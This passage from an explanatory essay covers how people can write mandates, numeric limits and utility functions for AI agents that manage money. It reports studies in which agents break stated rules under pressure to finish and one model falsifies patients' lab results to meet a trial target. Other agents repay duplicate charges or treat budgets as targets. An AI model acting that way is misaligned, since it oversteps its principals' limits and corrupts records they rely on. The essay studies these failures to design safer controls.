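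A mandate in ordinary language can include the reasons behind a person's tolerance for risk, which the other formats have no place for. Given only a γ of 3, an agent would put 52% of Ana's savings in shares whether she wanted the money for retirement or for a house, and it would have no guidance if she decided to buy the house five years early. In a mandate, she can state what the money is for and make exceptions, such as no shares in retail companies, because a slump in shopping would already hurt her shop. She can also rank her aims in case they conflict, and list the decisions she wants to make herself.

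Financial advisers write similar documents, called investment policy statements, with their clients. CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* (2010) gives sample wording for each part, including the purpose of the money, who approves changes and how often to review the document. In one sample, up to 15% of the portfolio has to be available at five days' notice without a loss. In another, a fictional couple cannot tolerate losing more than 33% in any 12 months, and their adviser must act to limit further losses once they reach that point. The guide argues that such a statement may be most useful when markets are in turmoil, because it gives people a plan to follow when their emotions might lead them to act less prudently.

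It also warns against templates. Ana's portfolio is 52% shares, so if she copied the 33% figure, shares would have to fall by about 63% before the portfolio lost that much. The sentence would look like a safeguard but almost never have any effect.

Banks have a counterpart called a risk appetite statement. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written mainly for the largest banks, defines it as a written account of how much risk, and what types, a bank will accept or avoid to reach its goals. The statement should contain numbers and explain the bank's motives for taking or avoiding particular risks. Motives help an agent in cases that a number doesn't cover. Suppose Ana allows at most 5% in any one company's shares. An agent that knows only the limit could also lend money to the same company. If it knows that she wants to be able to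 survive any single company's failure, it should count the loan toward the limit too.

The Financial Stability Board also asks banks to record the assumptions behind their plans and to cover both normal and stressed markets. Ana could record her assumption that the shop will pay her living costs. If the shop closes, the agent can treat that part of the mandate as out of date.

### A mandate for Ana

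A first draft for her $100,000 might look like this, with the phrases that the agent has to interpret in italics:

> This money is for a house I hope to buy *in about ten years*. I want it to grow, but I *couldn't stand a big loss*. Keep *about half* of it in *broad* share funds and the rest in safe bonds. *Reduce exposure if volatility rises sharply*, but *don't panic* when prices fall. Keep *enough cash for emergencies*, and ask me before you do anything *unusual*.

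Most people would understand this, and two careful agents could still follow it in quite different ways.

| Phrase | Two reasonable readings | What Ana could write instead |
|---|---|---|
| in about ten years | on a fixed date, or whenever the right house comes up | between 2035 and 2038 |
| couldn't stand a big loss | $5,000 in a month, or $30,000 over several years | lose more than $10,000 in at most one year out of 20 |
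| about half | 45% to 55%, or 40% to 60% | 52%, and trade if it drifts by more than five points |
| broad | 500 American companies, or thousands worldwide | worldwide index funds |
| reduce exposure if volatility rises sharply | sell a little after a bad week, or sell most shares after a bad year | leave it out, or give a measure, a threshold and an amount |
| don't panic | hold the shares, or buy more to restore the mix | after a fall, buy shares until they are back at 52% |
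| enough cash for emergencies | one month's expenses, or six months' | $10,000 that I can have within five days |
| unusual | a new kind of investment, or a large trade | anything except the two funds, and any trade above $10,000 |

The instruction about volatility is the hardest to follow, though it sounds precise. Suppose share prices normally move by 1% a day, which amounts to a volatility of about 16% a year, and then move by 2.5% on two days in the same week. An agent that measures volatility over the past week would get about 28% and sell, while one that measures it over the past year would still get about 16% and hold.

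Even if both agents agreed that volatility had risen to 24%, they might disagree about how much to sell. Under the approximation used earlier, Ana should cut her stocks from 52% to 23% of her portfolio if they still return 7% a year on average. But investors may demand a higher return for holding stocks in a turbulent market. If the average return rose to 12%, 52% would still be right. If an agent cut her stocks to 23% because of a brief scare and left them there, it would cost her the equivalent of about $320 a year.

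Clear instructions can also conflict. Suppose Ana tells the agent to keep 52% in shares, and to cut risk once she has lost $15,000. If shares fall by 30%, she loses $15,600, and shares make up only 43% of what is left. The first instruction then requires the agent to buy about $7,500 of shares, while the second requires it to sell some. Ana needs to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. For example, she could give priority to the loss limit only in the last three years before she buys the house.

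### Written instructions compared with choices

Few people would think of all this unprompted, so it matters how well an ordinary, imperfect mandate works. The most direct test is Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, in which an agent predicted people's new choices from either their 13 earlier choices or their written instructions. Participants had at least a minute to write and could look back at their choices and each lottery's average payment, spread, and best and worst outcomes. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who pasted in text, since they wanted to study what people write themselves.

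The agents received the earlier choices or the instructions as text, without any further training.

| What the prediction was based on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

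Two well-selected choices between lotteries did as well as the written instructions. They had to come from the harder pairs, probably because nearly everyone picks the same lottery when one is obviously better.

The gap of three percentage points is small, less than half a choice per person over 13 choices. Most of it seems to come from the writing, since Claude's instructions recovered two of the three points. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants', and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it.

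A model doesn't necessarily write better instructions than a person, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions led to a match rate of only 71%. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it followed Claude's instructions, so its weakness was in writing instructions rather than applying them.

Some preferences are also harder to put into words than others. Suppose a man prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Many people choose this way. Expected utility theory predicts the same preference in both pairs, because the second is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If he writes "pick the safer option", the agent will get the first pair right and the second wrong. Six of the 13 pairs were used to test for reversals of this kind. Among participants who showed none, instructions and choices worked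 about equally well. Each reversal, up to four, lowered the match rate by 4.1 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices.

Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, 56% picked the better one (excluding ties), which is not reliably better than chance. A developer should therefore test both methods on a few new choices instead of asking Ana which she prefers.

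If an agent has both Ana's instructions and her past choices, it also needs to know which to follow when they disagree. The two led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. Ana could avoid the problem by stating whether her written mandate overrides her past behavior or the reverse.

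The experiment favored choices more than real life would, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Ellis and Huang repeated two of the pairs with prizes ten times as large and made only slight changes to most of the others. A written principle might carry over better to an unfamiliar decision, such as the supplier's discount. The lotteries also had no purpose, deadline or exceptions, so participants didn't need to express the things that only a mandate can. The results are a good reason for Ana to get help writing her mandate. She could let a model draft the part about risk from a few of her choices, then correct the draft and add what the choices can't show.

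### Savers and negotiators

People leave out even more when nobody has just shown them a set of lotteries. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and each request averaged 27. Only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount, and 40% of the investment requests mentioned the writer's attitude to risk. When people mentioned it, GPT-5.2 recommended about two percentage points less in shares on average. That average includes both cautious and bold writers, so opposite effects may have partly canceled out.

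Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated people who followed the model's advice every year from age 22. They compared the savers' own prompts with a structured one that included the person's age, income, job status and savings, assumptions about returns and taxes, and an instruction to act as a professional adviser. With the structured prompt, people who lost their jobs cut their spending less and drew more on their savings. The advice also relied less on round numbers and rules of thumb.

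The structured prompt had little effect on investment risk. The advice implied a γ of 5.3 with the savers' own prompts and 4.7 with the structured one. With both, GPT-5.2 mostly let the share in stocks drift with the market instead of restoring the original mix. Listing the facts therefore seems to help an agent take account of risk capacity, but Ana would still have to state her tolerance and ask for rebalancing. Even when GPT-5.2 received the same prompt five times, its recommended share in stocks varied, typically with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. A deviation of that size would cost Ana only about $16 a year.

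It is hard to tell from such data whether two savers got different advice because they wanted different things or because one wrote a better prompt. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra avoided this problem by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for one agent to buy a used Toyota and another to sell it. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 for the car as a trade-in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000. A deal at $20,500 would therefore earn the seller an extra $2,500 and save the buyer $1,500. Participants received a bonus based on these gains and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

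People who negotiated for themselves usually split the gains evenly. The agents' results varied at least as much as theirs. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and the writers' measured characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17%. Changing the model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective instructions "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

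This matters for risk because driving a hard bargain is a gamble. A seller's agent that refuses $20,000 and holds out for $21,000 gives up a sure gain of $2,000 for a chance at $3,000. Holding out yields more on average only if the chance of a deal at $21,000 is above two-thirds. Badly written instructions can lead an agent to take this gamble for someone who would have declined it. Some participants may have written tougher instructions because they liked risk, but bonuses were a few dollars at most, so this preference probably explains little of the variation.

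Participants also saw examples of good and bad instructions. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions*, the bad examples set strict boundaries, such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy with overall goals.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found much less effect from instructions. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded real belongings with one another. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from the aggressive style. The model mattered more, since Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

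A trial with 69 people could easily miss a modest effect. The employees also answered an interviewer's questions instead of writing their own prompts, so differences in writing skill would have mattered less. Still, the asking prices showed up in the results and the tone did not. Ana will probably achieve more by writing "at most $10,000" than by writing "be very, very careful".

### How an agent fills the gaps

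Better writing can't remove every gap in a mandate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare instructions for an AI system to a contract. Economists have long regarded a complete contract, which would specify what to do in every possible situation, as practically impossible. Nobody can foresee every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time. Some conditions are too vague to describe or too hard to check. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

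People manage with incomplete contracts because they share a background of laws and customs. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. She walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows her employer would object and might charge her for the damage or fire her. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to draw on such norms too, because nobody can write all of them into the instructions.

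Today's language models have learned many of these norms. Only 6% of the savers in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues mentioned needing ready access to money, but 84% of GPT-5.2's answers covered it, often with advice to build an emergency fund. That helped the savers, because almost everyone needs some money for emergencies. Ana also doesn't need to tell the agent not to break the law or spend her savings on lottery tickets.

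Norms help much less with risk tolerance itself, because sensible people differ. If Ana doesn't state hers, the agent falls back on the model's default or on what seems typical of people like her. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The second label lowered the recommended share in diversified stocks by about half a percentage point, a small change that the writers hadn't asked for.

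Norms can also conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what the worker should do if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, and going around the vase would take too long. Ana's agent could face a milder conflict. If a supplier warns of a shortage, the agent could order a large stock to protect her regular customers or a small one to protect her cash. Many shopkeepers would defend either decision, so the agent can't infer from common sense which one Ana would prefer.

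Being specific about only one aim can make a mandate worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on pay which found that rewarding teachers for test scores can draw their effort away from skills the tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. If Ana demands a return of exactly 7% a year but asks only vaguely for safety, the agent can measure its progress toward the return but has to guess what she means by safety, so it may take too much risk to reach 7%. The comparison with teachers is loose, since nobody pays the agent for its returns. Ana can avoid the problem by being equally specific about the loss she would accept.

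### When the agent should ask

Some gaps in the mandate are better left open until more information arrives. Ana doesn't need to decide now what to do if she inherits a second house, as long as the agent recognizes that the mandate doesn't cover this and comes back to her.

Agents don't always do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current AI systems comply with almost anything that doesn't violate a safety rule, and that agents should also stop when a harmless request is ambiguous in its context. The problem grows when one agent passes work to another. Ana's travel agent might know that she must never miss the last flight of the day, but ask a booking agent only for "a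 cheap flight".

An agent that asked about everything would save her no time, so the mandate should limit questions to decisions where a mistake would be serious. Tomašev and colleagues recommend more care with irreversible actions, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than with drafts. In *Project Deal*, the agents could not consult anyone once trading had begun, and one of them bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake that a single question would have prevented.

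A second draft of Ana's mandate could take all of this into account:

> This money is for a house I hope to buy between 2035 and 2038. I would rather buy a smaller house than none, so take less risk as the date approaches. Until 2032, keep 52% in worldwide stock funds and the rest in safe bonds, including $10,000 I can get within five days. Trade back to 52% if the share in stocks drifts by more than five points, even after a crash, because I can wait for prices to recover. I assume my shop will pay my living costs. Ask me if that changes, or if you estimate that I would lose more than $10,000 in more than one year out of 20. Also ask before you buy anything else or make a trade above $10,000. If I don't answer, make no new investments.

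This version is about twice as long as the first, and the agent still has to judge how fast to reduce risk after 2032. But unlike the first, it specifies what the money is for, which of Ana's aims comes first and what to do if she can't be reached. The mandate can't block the agent from making a $50,000 trade without asking. To do that, Ana would need a limit that her broker or bank enforces.

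## Setting numeric limits

Numeric limits come in several kinds, and each leaves something open.

| Kind | Example for Ana's $100,000 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Position cap | At most 5% in any one company | Many companies that fall together |
| Order cap | No trade above $10,000 | Many smaller trades |
| Maximum loss | No new investments once the account is $15,000 below its peak | Losses that arrive all at once |
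| Volatility limit | A standard deviation of at most 10% a year | Rare losses that haven't happened yet |
| Value at risk | At most a 5% chance of losing over $10,000 in a year | How large the loss is in that 5% |
| Expected shortfall | An average loss of at most $12,500 in the worst 5% of years | Which of the permitted options is best |
| Permission level | Ask before buying anything except the two funds | Whether Ana looks closely before she approves |

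Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a stated small probability. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives the example of a trader with a one-day 99% value-at-risk limit of $1 million. A trader at that limit would lose more than $1 million on two or three trading days a year. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst cases.

A program can check the first three kinds with prices and arithmetic. Volatility, value at risk and expected shortfall also require estimates of what might happen. Ana should get these estimates from somewhere other than the agent, because an agent that estimates its own risks can comply with a limit by underestimating them.

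Developers usually combine several limits. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Software checks each of the agent's orders against caps on the amount at stake per trade, in total and per event, since several contracts can depend on the same event. The software also closes any position that has lost a fixed share of its cost, and blocks new positions once the account has fallen too far from its peak.

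A cap on order size doesn't always cap the loss. Suppose the agent sells an option that can require Ana to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets her sell them at $95. She receives $100 for the pair and can lose at most $400. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, calculate that without the second option she could lose $9,900, although she would still have sold only one contract. They examined 22 options-trading systems that can place orders, and only four enforced a maximum loss before opening a position.

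### A dangerous strategy that complies

Suppose Ana allows at most a 5% chance of losing over $10,000 in a year. Her agent finds a strategy that gains $4,000 with probability 96% and loses $60,000 with probability 4%. The strategy meets her limit, and its average gain is 0.96 × 4,000 − 0.04 × 60,000 = $1,440.

To find out what it is worth to her, count wealth in units of $100,000 again and use her γ of 3:

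0.96/1.04² + 0.04/0.4² ≈ 1.138

The certainty equivalent is 1/√1.138, or about $93,760, so Ana would be better off doing nothing. The table compares the strategy with three others, using the earlier assumptions about shares and bonds.

| Strategy | Chance of losing over $10,000 | Average result | Average in the worst 5% of cases | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in cash | 0% | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
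| All in safe bonds | 0% | +$3,000 | +$3,000 | $103,000 |
| 52% in shares | 3.5% | +$5,080 | −$12,080 | $104,040 |
| The rare-loss strategy | 4% | +$1,440 | −$47,200 | $93,760 |

All four strategies comply with the limit, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one. The limit would also permit the last strategy if the possible loss were $90,000. Adding a target would increase the danger. If Ana asked for at least $4,000 a year, the rare-loss strategy would reach the target 96% of the time, while the portfolio with 52% in shares would reach it only about 55% of the time.

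The economists Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2001 that limiting the chance of a large loss can lead even a perfectly rational investor to lose more when large losses occur. The cheapest way to keep that chance below a set level is to protect the portfolio in moderately bad markets and leave it exposed in the worst ones, where protection costs the most. An investor who maximizes expected utility under this limit often holds more in risky assets than one without it. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of the loss instead.

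A limit on expected shortfall works similarly. In the worst five of every 100 cases, the rare-loss strategy loses $60,000 four times and gains $4,000 once, for an average loss of $47,200. A limit of $12,500 would therefore block this strategy but permit the 52% portfolio. A limit of $10,000 would block both, so Ana can't reuse the figure from her old limit.

Expected shortfall still depends on a good estimate of the rare loss. The strategy has a 66% chance of going ten years without one, in which case its record would show ten equal annual gains and no volatility. Among the strategies that pass, the limit still doesn't distinguish cash from the portfolio that suits Ana best.

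### Spending caps have the same gap

A purchasing agent can stay within its budget and still spend badly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers. In the tasks that mainly tested buying within a budget, 304 of 324 runs succeeded. But when a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but paid again in all nine of its cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused in all nine. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the service used to run the models. The sums ranged from fractions of a cent to a few cents, but a larger budget would also allow any duplicate payment that fit within it.

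Agents may also treat a limit as a target. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), three models worked on 72 tasks that they could solve with cheap evidence, and all three spent more as the budget grew. Agents may make the opposite mistake too, treating a target as a limit. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), shopping agents met the budget 85% of the time when the user stated a maximum and 87% when the user gave a range, but only 49% when the user asked them to spend "around" a certain amount. They often spent too little, apparently because they took the figure for a maximum. If Ana wants the agent to spend about $1,000, she should write "between $900 and $1,100".

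### In the prompt or in software

Ana can write a limit in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to apply it, or have software outside the model check every action. Limits in the prompt often work. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna trade on past market data with and without an instruction to hold at least 30% in cash when conditions looked uncertain or bad. The instruction lowered the share in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average. In another test, three models could borrow to invest, but none did. No rule in the prompt measurably improved the agents' choice of stocks, however.

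Nothing in those tests pushed the agent to break the rule. Results from live services are less reassuring. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two of their own services, where people set up agents to trade crypto assets. Users of both could set sliders from 1 to 5 for preferences such as risk tolerance and trading frequency, and could also write a strategy. In the first service, the sliders prevailed. Insistent text made the least active agents trade more, but only within bounds. In the second, where most accounts used practice money, text routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency, so users could not rely on that slider as a limit.

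Barton and colleagues also tried to make agents more careful by having them state how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened positions, but this didn't change the size of the positions they took. Those that stated the distance had forced closures 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, probably because aggressive agents were more inclined to state it.

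A limit in the prompt also can't help when an agent is wrong about what it is doing. In February 2026, a trading agent named Lobstar Wilde sent about 52 million tokens of a cryptocurrency to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reported that this was 1,000 times the intended number and worth roughly $250,000. *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR (~$442K, ~5% supply)* (Whale Alert, 2026) put the value at about $442,000 and attributed the transfer to a probable decimal error. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000, so the cash loss was probably smaller than either figure.

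The intended gift was worth a few hundred dollars. A wallet capped at $1,000 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked the transfer the agent actually made. The same cap in the prompt would probably have failed, because the agent seems to have underestimated how much it was sending. For the same reason, the wallet has to calculate the dollar value itself.

### When a goal presses against the limit

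*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not finish without breaking a rule. For example, an agent had to make a payment that needed two signatures, but it had only one signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so an agent that kept the rule had to stop and report. In half of the runs with a rule, the agent also had instructions to keep going until the task was done, and software sent it back to work whenever it stopped early. The table shows how often the agents broke the rule.

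| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke the rule had rarely overlooked it. When the rule was in a document and the agents were under pressure to finish, 98% of violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. Violation rates under these conditions differed widely between models. GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 90%.

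Ana should therefore put her limits in the instruction, not in an attached policy. Even then, the agents under pressure broke the rule in about one of every 12 tasks. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work, where the goal and the limit seldom conflict, but they are most likely to conflict when the limit matters.

A performance target can create the same pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where reaching a target honestly was difficult or impossible. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the laboratory results of 25 other patients as typing errors and overwrote them with values that made those patients eligible. Across all the scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate violations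 ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20.

Most of these rules concerned ethics or law rather than financial risk, and all 12 models now have successors. But newer models weren't reliably better. They violated rules less often than their predecessors in five model families and more often in four. If Ana sets a target return, she should add that the agent must miss the target if reaching it would mean exceeding the limits.

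### What current products enforce

Coinbase for Agents lets customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase connect an AI agent to their accounts. At launch, a customer could give the agent the main account or confine it to a separate portfolio, with no access to their other holdings. Maximum trade sizes and spending rules weren't yet available, but Coinbase promised them "soon". A separate portfolio already limits the total loss, provided the agent can't borrow. If Ana puts $5,000 in it, the agent can lose at most $5,000.

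Coinbase's payment tools for agents go further. According to the company's documentation, only the user can set or change the maximum for each payment and each session, and the agent can't send money to an arbitrary address. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* also keeps the wallet's private keys away from the model, so a misled agent can't reveal them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a shared standard for purchases by agents. Its "mandates" are digitally signed records rather than instructions in ordinary language. In an earlier version, an Intent Mandate let the agent buy within stated constraints while the user was away, and a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of particular items. The current specification links a Checkout Mandate, for what the agent buys, to a Payment Mandate, for how it pays. Either side can use these as evidence in a dispute. According to Eco, users who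 will be absent sign open versions of these mandates in advance, listing the allowed merchants and acceptable items. Ana could authorize flour from two suppliers without approving each order, but she would still have to decide how much flour is worth buying.

Coding agents, which write and run software, rely mostly on permission levels. A typical setting lets the agent read files freely but requires it to ask before editing them or running a command. Users can often turn off some or all of these requests. Limits by type of action suit this work because an agent can delete a database without spending money, so a spending cap wouldn't prevent it.

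An approval step protects the principal only if someone other than the agent approves. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order from an agent, but Wang and Saxena point out that the same agent can request the trial run and then confirm the order. They scored 26 options-trading systems, including some that only give advice, and 17 could trade without any required human step. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforced some limit outside the model before a trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found no such limits in the designs of academic trading agents, although several of them are mandatory for conventional trading algorithms.

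FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which sets out the regulator's concerns for 2026, warns that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It creates no new requirements, but suggests that firms consider how to restrict what agents can do, where people should oversee them and how to track their actions. In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among the types that brokerage firms are beginning to explore.

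### Small actions that add up

If Ana's broker blocks trades above $10,000, her agent can still move $50,000 in five trades. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a simulated market, where a limit on each order can block one order for 60 units but allow six orders for 10 units each. A cap on the total of all open orders prevents this. Ana would need a similar cap on the total value of her agent's trades per week or month.

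Repeated costs can also build up without any single large decision. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task may spend only a few cents per attempt, but without a cap on the total, it can spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Khan looked specifically for such incidents, so the list doesn't show how common they are. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models tend to keep spending on tasks that are unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user early. A second, lower limit at which the agent has to report back would give Ana a chance to stop it.

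Risk also accumulates under a limit on probability. The rare-loss strategy has a 4% chance each year of losing $60,000, which is within the limit every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

### Limits that are too tight

Tight limits can stop an agent from doing its job. In simulations by Nandi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to keep offering to both buy and sell, and it traded about 15% less with the full set of limits than without them. The cap on total orders caused only nine of its 89 rejections, while 63 came from a rule against offering too many different prices. When Nandi and colleagues lowered the cap on total orders to 10 units, a simple trading program that always offered 12 couldn't trade at all.

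Ana can estimate such costs before she sets a limit. Her shop's average profit is highest, at $540 a day, when the agent orders 180 items at $4 each. A cap of $500 per order limits the agent to 125 items and reduces the average profit to about $490. A cap of $200 limits it to 50 items and reduces the average profit to about $258. The $500 cap may be worth the lost profit for the protection it gives against a large mistake, but the $200 cap would cost her more than half of her profit.

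### Limits that anyone can check

The best reason to set numeric limits is that they work even when the agent misreads everything else. A cap in the broker's software applies however the model interprets "cautious", however strongly it favors finishing the task, and even if a false message has misled it. Ana can test the cap by having the agent place an order for $10,001. The checks in *Beyond Forecasting* record a reason for each rejection, so a person can later see which limit stopped which order.

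Barton and colleagues estimate that a fixed rule of closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced closures. The rule still wouldn't have made the agents profitable.

Software limits can fail too. During one 48-hour period in the same service, a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exits meant to protect them. Rejecting any order whose automatic exit couldn't be set up at the same time would have been safer.

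Someone also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends that agents trading the same stock stop trading instead of selling their positions, since many forced sales at once could push the price down further. Stopping also gives Ana time to find out whether the agent made a mistake or the market fell.

But an agent could leave all $100,000 in cash for ten years without breaking any of her limits on trades or losses. She would end up with about $34,000 less than if it had bought safe bonds.

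## Giving the agent a utility function

Limits only rule options out, while a utility function ranks the options that remain. An agent with one would move Ana's idle cash into safe bonds because they score higher than cash. It could also judge offers that nobody has graded from conservative to aggressive, such as the supplier's 20% discount for paying a year in advance.

Suppose the order costs $20,000 at full price, or $16,000 in advance. If the supplier delivers, Ana saves $4,000. If it fails, she loses the $16,000 and has to buy the goods elsewhere for $20,000, which leaves her $16,000 worse off than if she had paid full price. On average, she gains by paying in advance as long as the chance of failure is below 20%. Her γ of 3 lowers that threshold. If she would have $100,000 left after paying full price, the two options tie when

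(1 − p)/1.04² + p/0.84² = 1

which gives a chance of failure, p, of about 15%. The agent still has to estimate the supplier's actual chance of failure, but Ana doesn't have to write a rule for this offer or for the next one.

### Fitting the function to choices

To build such a function for Ana, a developer first collects choices from her, with stakes like those the agent will handle, and then picks a family of functions. The formula with γ describes people who will risk the same share of their wealth however rich they are. Another common family describes people who will risk the same number of dollars however rich they are. A family with more parameters can fit more patterns of choice, but the developer has to collect more choices from Ana to estimate them.

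People also contradict themselves, so the developer needs a rule that allows for slips. The usual one is the logit rule:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

Here d is how many dollars more the gamble is worth to Ana than keeping her money, and s measures how noisy her choices are. If s is $1,000, she accepts the gamble 95% of the time when it is worth $3,000 more, 73% of the time when it is worth $1,000 more, and half the time when it is worth the same.

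Suppose the developer offers Ana an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing some smaller amount. She accepts when the possible loss is $10,000, refuses at $11,000, accepts at $12,000 and refuses at $15,000. No value of γ fits all four answers unless Ana made a mistake, but some values make her answers much more likely than others. The last column of the table assumes that the six values of γ were equally likely before she answered.

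| γ | Probability of these four answers | Chance that this γ is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 14% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 33% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 31% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 4% |

The best fit is 3, but 4 is almost as good. In practice, a program would estimate s as well and try values between the whole numbers.

Measuring d in dollars avoids making an extremely cautious person look like someone who chooses at random. This can happen when the logit rule uses the difference between the two options' utility scores, as many researchers have it do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out, citing earlier work, that with the γ formula this difference can shrink toward zero as γ rises.

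The last step before using the function is to test it on choices that weren't used to fit it. Wang and colleagues fitted ten families of functions to the lottery choices of six small language models. The best function predicted 94% of one model's new choices but only 60% of another's, where guessing would get about half. The fitting produced parameter values for the second model too, but they explain very little of its behavior. People are also hard to predict. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent that had 13 of a person's choices matched 74% of the new ones. If Ana's function predicts her new choices no better than a crude rule such as "take the higher average", the developer shouldn't use it.

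### From γ to a share in stocks

For a portfolio of stocks and safe bonds, the function leads to a short formula, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969:

share in stocks = (expected excess return) / (γ × variance)

The excess return is what stocks earn on average above safe bonds, and the variance is the square of their volatility. The formula follows from the approximation in the earlier sections, in which the return from stocks grows in proportion to w but the penalty grows in proportion to w². At the best share, the last dollar moved into stocks adds as much return as penalty.

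Those sections assumed a volatility of 16%, which gave Ana 52% in stocks. A volatility of 18% is just as defensible, and with an excess return of 4% it gives:

| γ | Share in stocks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 6 | 21% |

If Ana's γ is 3, an agent that uses either 2 or 6 costs her the equivalent of about $206 a year on her $100,000. The losses are equal because the share depends on 1/γ, and 1/3 is halfway between 1/2 and 1/6. An error of one point in γ therefore matters much more for a bold investor than for a cautious one.

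The agent's beliefs about the market matter as much as γ does. If it expects stocks to beat bonds by 3% instead of 4%, it puts 31% of Ana's money in stocks, the same share it would choose if it mistook her γ for 4. Nobody knows the expected return to within one percentage point. The formula also ignores when she will need the money, so the developer has to handle her risk capacity separately.

### Leaving the calculation to ordinary code

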